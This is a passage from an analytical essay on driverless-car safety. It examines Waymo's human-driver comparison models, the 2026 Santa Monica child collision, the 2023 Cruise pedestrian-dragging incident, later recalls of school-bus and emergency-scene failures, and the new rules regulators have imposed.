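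However, some apparent weaknesses in human driving are useful. When Schumann and colleagues removed evidence accumulation, the simulated driver made a new plan at every step and responded much sooner. It avoided every crash with the car that turned without stopping, but it usually crashed when the oncoming car crossed at a shallow angle. It braked before it could determine which way to steer, stopped in the other car's path and could no longer move aside. The original version had waited a moment, which gave it time to determine where the other car was going.

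In another experiment, the researchers made the simulated driver certain about what the other vehicle would do. The simulated driver avoided every collision in the head-on and junction cases, but only because the other vehicle behaved as predicted. If the oncoming car had turned back into its own lane, the swerve might have caused a collision.

Limited planning is different because considering more plans reduced the number of crashes. A computer can consider far more plans than a person, so there is no reason to build this limit into an automated car. A court or regulator asking whether a human could have prevented a collision still needs a model that includes the limit. An engineer deciding how well a car should perform can treat the human result as a minimum, as Waymo does by requiring test results at least as good as NIEON's.

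It is also unclear whether ReD represents a careful and competent driver, which is how Waymo describes it and the standard in Regulation 157. Schumann and colleagues fitted it to the behaviour of study participants in general, without selecting the careful ones, so it seems closer to an ordinary driver who is paying attention. Olleja made a similar criticism of the regulation's threshold model.

### Starting from the car's own speed

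A careful driver prevents many emergencies by slowing down early, but NIEON cannot do this because it takes over only when the conflict begins. As Scanlon and colleagues explain, it starts with whatever the tested car was already doing, including its speed and position.

They designed it this way to measure emergency responses separately from ordinary caution. This can also count against Waymo, because the comparison with NIEON excludes collisions that Waymo's software prevented without any urgent manoeuvre. In Waymo's simulations of the Chandler crashes, the software prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions this way, for example by slowing early for a car turning across its path.

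But if a car approaches too fast, so does NIEON. Kusano and colleagues give an example of how the standard shifts with the car. A new version of Waymo's software braked earlier and harder for some pedestrians, whereas the previous version had slowed slightly and passed close by them. The more cautious behaviour led to more simulated collisions, but it also changed when NIEON began to respond, so the result relative to NIEON worsened by only one collision. The comparison is therefore little help in judging which version approached pedestrians more sensibly.

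Waymo says that ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates trouble and avoids the conflict. The three published comparisons with people do not test this because they all begin with another vehicle causing an emergency.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV in front, and crossed into the path of the Waymo car, which was coming the other way at 17 mph.

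Waymo said that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (*Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The model was presumably NIEON, because the journal did not accept the ReD paper until May.

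If the estimate is right, the car's quicker response made a large difference, because the car would have had more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. But the estimate is very sensitive to timing. If the car and the human both braked at 8 m/s², about as hard as a car can on a dry road, slowing from 17 to 6 mph would take 3.2 m and slowing from 17 to 14 mph would take 1.2 m. The human would therefore have started braking 2 m later, only about a quarter of a second at 17 mph. If he had started a tenth of a second sooner, he would have hit her at about 12 mph, and if he had started a tenth of a second later, at about 16 mph. Ordinary variation between attentive drivers is larger than that, so the model isn't precise enough to justify a single figure of 14 mph.

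The estimate also assumes that the human would have been driving at 17 mph. The NTSB found that the speed limit there was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph zone only about 12 m earlier. Because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, a small difference matters. The braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped any car travelling at less than

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

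in the same distance. If the Waymo car had been doing 15 mph and had started to brake at the same point, it would have stopped just short of the girl. A slower car would have reached that point at a different time, so this does not prove that it would have missed her. It does show that driving 2 mph slower could have mattered as much as reacting a quarter of a second sooner.

A careful driver might well have slowed down more beside a queue of cars outside a school. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the collision. According to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation concerns whether the car was appropriately cautious given the time of day, the nearby school and the children present. Waymo's estimate can't be used to settle this question because it assumes that the human driver approaches at the same speed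 as the car. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary findings on 3 March.

Other complaints from schools also concern behaviour that a collision-avoidance test would not measure. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, some of them after Waymo updated its software to correct the problem. A car can pass a stopped bus with no child in its path, so there may be no emergency for NIEON to respond to.

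NHTSA is also examining what the Waymo car did after it hit the girl. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and she got up and walked to the side of the road. A Waymo employee in Michigan then called emergency services and later told the car to pull over to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

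## The 2023 Cruise collision in San Francisco: what to do after hitting someone

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi with nobody in it. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a San Francisco company owned mostly by General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped, then almost at once pulled over with her underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica a little over two years later instead stayed in its lane until an employee told it to pull over.

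Cruise (2024) published two outside reviews it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the collision, although Cruise redacted parts of that analysis. Neither review's scope included safety recommendations for the car's design. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two reviews' timelines and drew engineering lessons from the crash.

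### From the crosswalk to the final stop

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the far crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, while the robotaxi and the Nissan pull away from a green light |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | She stops there because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
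| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 m short of where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a fault in the wheels' rotation and begins to stop the car |
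| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest with a rear wheel on her leg |

The robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane in time. Koopman points out that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also checked whether she or the Nissan would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. Almost two seconds before they collided, its predictions for the two were consistent with a collision.

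Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if its software had commanded braking as she landed, but the software did so half a second later. It had begun to lose track of her after the Nissan hit her, and it braked only because it detected an unidentified object in the road ahead.

### Why the software took it for a side impact

Cruise had written a procedure for the moments after a collision. That evening it ran as follows:

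1. **Detect the collision.** The sensors registered contact.
2. **Identify what the car hit.** The procedure distinguished only between large objects, such as vehicles, and everything else, which it treated as a person. It therefore made no difference that the software no longer classified her as a pedestrian.
3. **Locate the impact.** The software worked this out from where it had been tracking objects just before contact. The woman lay so close to the front of the car that its own body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view. The resulting track put her beside the car.
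4. **Choose a response.** For a frontal impact with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop. The procedure treated a side impact as less severe and called for an "outermost lane stop", which means pulling over.
5. **Check whether the car is already in a suitable place.** It was in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software set off to find a better spot.

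Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. The components worked as Cruise had designed them, but with bad information about where the woman was and where the road ended. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed still, but only by luck, because it would still have located the impact wrongly.

The software also failed to recognise the pedestrian during the pullover. Her body held back the wheels until one spun and another turned at a different speed from the rest, which the software treated as a mechanical problem. If it had not done so, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

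### The minimal risk condition

Cruise designed the pullover to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle must reach when it cannot continue. The term comes from J3016, in which the engineering society SAE defines the vocabulary of automated driving. Koopman warns that the name is too strong, since the definition requires a stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily the state with the lowest risk.

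Cruise's procedure for technical faults shows how the idea normally works. With a minor fault, the car finishes its shift or returns to the depot. With a more serious one, it pulls over. If it has partly lost its ability to drive, it slows gradually while avoiding junctions and other dangerous places. It stops in its lane only if its main driving system fails completely.

That order makes sense for a fault. A car stopped in a traffic lane can block an ambulance, and other drivers may hit it or take risks steering around it. Cruise also had reason to clear the lane because its stranded cars had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency crews in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have influenced the design.

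The order assumes that driving a few more metres is harmless, which is no longer true once the car has hit a person. Suppose that waiting in the lane for a minute carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash as harmful as dragging someone. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. The real risk of waiting may be several times higher, but the software had estimated the woman's position from one visible leg, which could not justify nearly enough confidence that nobody was under the car.

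A wait for remote help could have been short, because Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then it was already moving again. One staff member saw on the video that the car had thrown the pedestrian onto its bonnet. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for such help after a collision and not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, is certain.

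Remote staff are a safeguard only if they act on what they see. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, although a bystander did. Cruise's staff initially recorded the event as a minor collision.

### What a human driver would have done

Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman too. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, but the Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Adding the two times overstates what a driver needs, because a car covers less distance while braking than it would at constant speed. The robotaxi travelled about 23 m between the two impacts. From its speed of 17.6 mph, a driver who started braking within about 2.4 seconds of the first impact would have stopped in that distance, and one who took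 2.7 seconds would have hit her at about 13 mph.

Some drivers within Exponent's range would therefore have avoided her if they saw the Nissan hit her and recognised the danger. Exponent thinks some drivers would have done both, while others might have missed the collision because of glare or a windscreen pillar. Its summary also suggests that the robotaxi might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that braking two seconds after that impact would have been enough to avoid her.

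It is much clearer what should have happened after the impact. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. This depends partly on sensing, since a driver feels and hears the bump and can get out to look. The robotaxi had comparable information, since a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

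Another part of a driver's response is the rule, which any driver can recite, to stay where you are after hitting someone. A driver also needs understanding to work out that a person who disappeared in front of the bumper is probably underneath. Koopman's companion article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), describes the software as in effect forgetting the pedestrian twice, once after the Nissan hit her and again after the robotaxi ran her over.

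Cruise's procedure already treated every unidentified object as a person. A further instruction to stay still after touching such an object, until a human had checked, would have protected the pedestrian without requiring the software to infer where she was. More cars would stand in traffic after hitting a bin or a traffic cone, but each needless wait would delay other drivers by only a few minutes.

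### The recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for officials but had not pointed out what happened after the first stop.

Cruise then recalled the collision-detection software on all 950 of its driverless systems. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, a car could pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise reported that with the new software, the car would have remained stationary on 2 October.

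Cruise estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. At the estimated rate, the chance of even one such collision in that distance was between 5% and 39%, so test driving would probably have missed the problem. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA. In a fleet that size, the same fault would cause such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks.

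The recall report does not explain how the new software determines when to keep the car still. It may locate impacts more accurately, which would help with a person lying in front of the car. Or it may keep the car still whenever the impact's location is uncertain, which would also cover unforeseen cases.

In May 2025, an electric scooter ran into a stationary robotaxi in San Francisco belonging to Zoox, an Amazon company, and the rider fell beside it. According to the company's account on NBC6, the robotaxi then moved off and completed its turn without touching the rider again. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) says that at under 0.5 m/s, the software could lose track of a person lying at certain spots right next to the car, and the car could then drive away. Zoox updated all 270 vehicles within two weeks.

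Locating frontal impacts more accurately would not have helped here, because the rider had hit the robotaxi and was lying beside it. A rule against moving until someone had accounted for everybody nearby would have covered both collisions.

### When stopping is the mistake

Robotaxis have also caused trouble by staying stopped. When a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, hundreds of Waymo cars stopped at intersections and some blocked emergency vehicles, according to Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns*. California drivers are supposed to treat a dead signal as a stop sign and take turns. One car that stops and waits for help does little harm, but hundreds doing so at once block the streets and compete for the same remote staff. A procedure written for a single car does not account for this.

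On 1 March 2026, as many as five robotaxis froze near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, as ambulances and police responded. One stood across the road for nearly a minute until a police officer climbed in and moved it, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues* (2026). The local ambulance service said the delay did not affect any patient's outcome.

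### When moving is the mistake

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its cars stopped correctly but set off again before the bus's lights were off or its arm was folded in. The Austin school district described one case in which a car passed while a student "was still in the road" (Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo replied that high safety standards mean recognising when its behaviour should be better, and recalled 3,067 vehicles.

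Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře* describes another Austin case, on 12 January 2026, in which the car stopped for the bus and contacted a remote worker, then drove past after the worker gave it wrong information. The safety of waiting for a human to check therefore depends on how well that person can see the scene and knows the rule.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo described these as "largely isolated incidents" and noted that the construction-zone case involved no collision or injury.

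Recognising an emergency scene is harder than staying still after an impact. Cones, flares and a police car parked at an angle can appear in too many arrangements to list, and a driver interprets them by working out what the people who placed them want drivers to do. Collins would call that collective knowledge. An engineer can still write a cautious default, such as slowing down and asking for help when these signs appear together, but a car that stops in the middle of the scene becomes an obstacle.

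### Whether the patches worked

Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone problems are the best evidence of what a patch achieves, because the company corrected both and regulators then watched for repeats. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry into the school-bus recall on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was in every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody reporting the violation.

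In the construction-zone case, Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June and resumed service before the November incursions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports the DMV's finding that the incursions happened despite these corrections.

In both cases, failures continued after the first patch. The patch may still have reduced the number of failures, but nobody has published how many buses and construction zones the cars passed before and after each update, so we can't tell.

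### How common these events are

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Streetsblog USA's opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) cites an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. Waymo itself reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as it put more cars on the road.

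These figures count a blocked ambulance or an illegally passed school bus only if a crash follows. Waymo's safety chief told a local television station that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, according to Education Week (2026). If that means 2,000 a week over about 20 weeks of term, the 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta that The Straits Times reports come to roughly one in 1,600 encounters. With Blad's higher count of 23 for Austin, the rate is about one in 1,400. The true rate could be higher, because other districts may not have been counting and some encounters presumably involve buses that have not stopped for children.

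There is no comparable figure for emergency scenes. In Austin's records from July 2023 to June 2026, a quarter of reported incidents involved a robotaxi blocking traffic or ignoring police directions. This is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often a robotaxi meets an ambulance and gets out of its way.

In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke or cones. It rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases". A single car may rarely come across a fire, but a city has emergencies every day, so a large fleet will keep encountering them.

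### What regulators now require

NHTSA gave developers until the end of July to present their solutions and is speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. The Streetsblog USA article argues that these standards should test exceptional situations as well as ordinary driving. Manufacturers would have to list the situations in which normal rules may conflict with emergency directions, show what the car does in each, and define what remote staff may authorise.

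The states have moved faster. California's DMV has barred Waymo from freeways until it proves its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has also suspended freeway rides in other states. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

Centrum.cz reports that since 1 July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to a car with no driver. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone could have been hurt. It must also answer emergency services within 30 seconds and get its cars out of a closed-off area within two minutes.

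The two-minute limit would have helped in Austin, but it could have done harm after the Cruise collision. The emergency crew there asked Cruise's remote staff not to move the car while they freed the woman underneath. A duty to clear the area therefore needs an exception for a car that may have someone under it or against it, and somebody has to check for this before the car moves.
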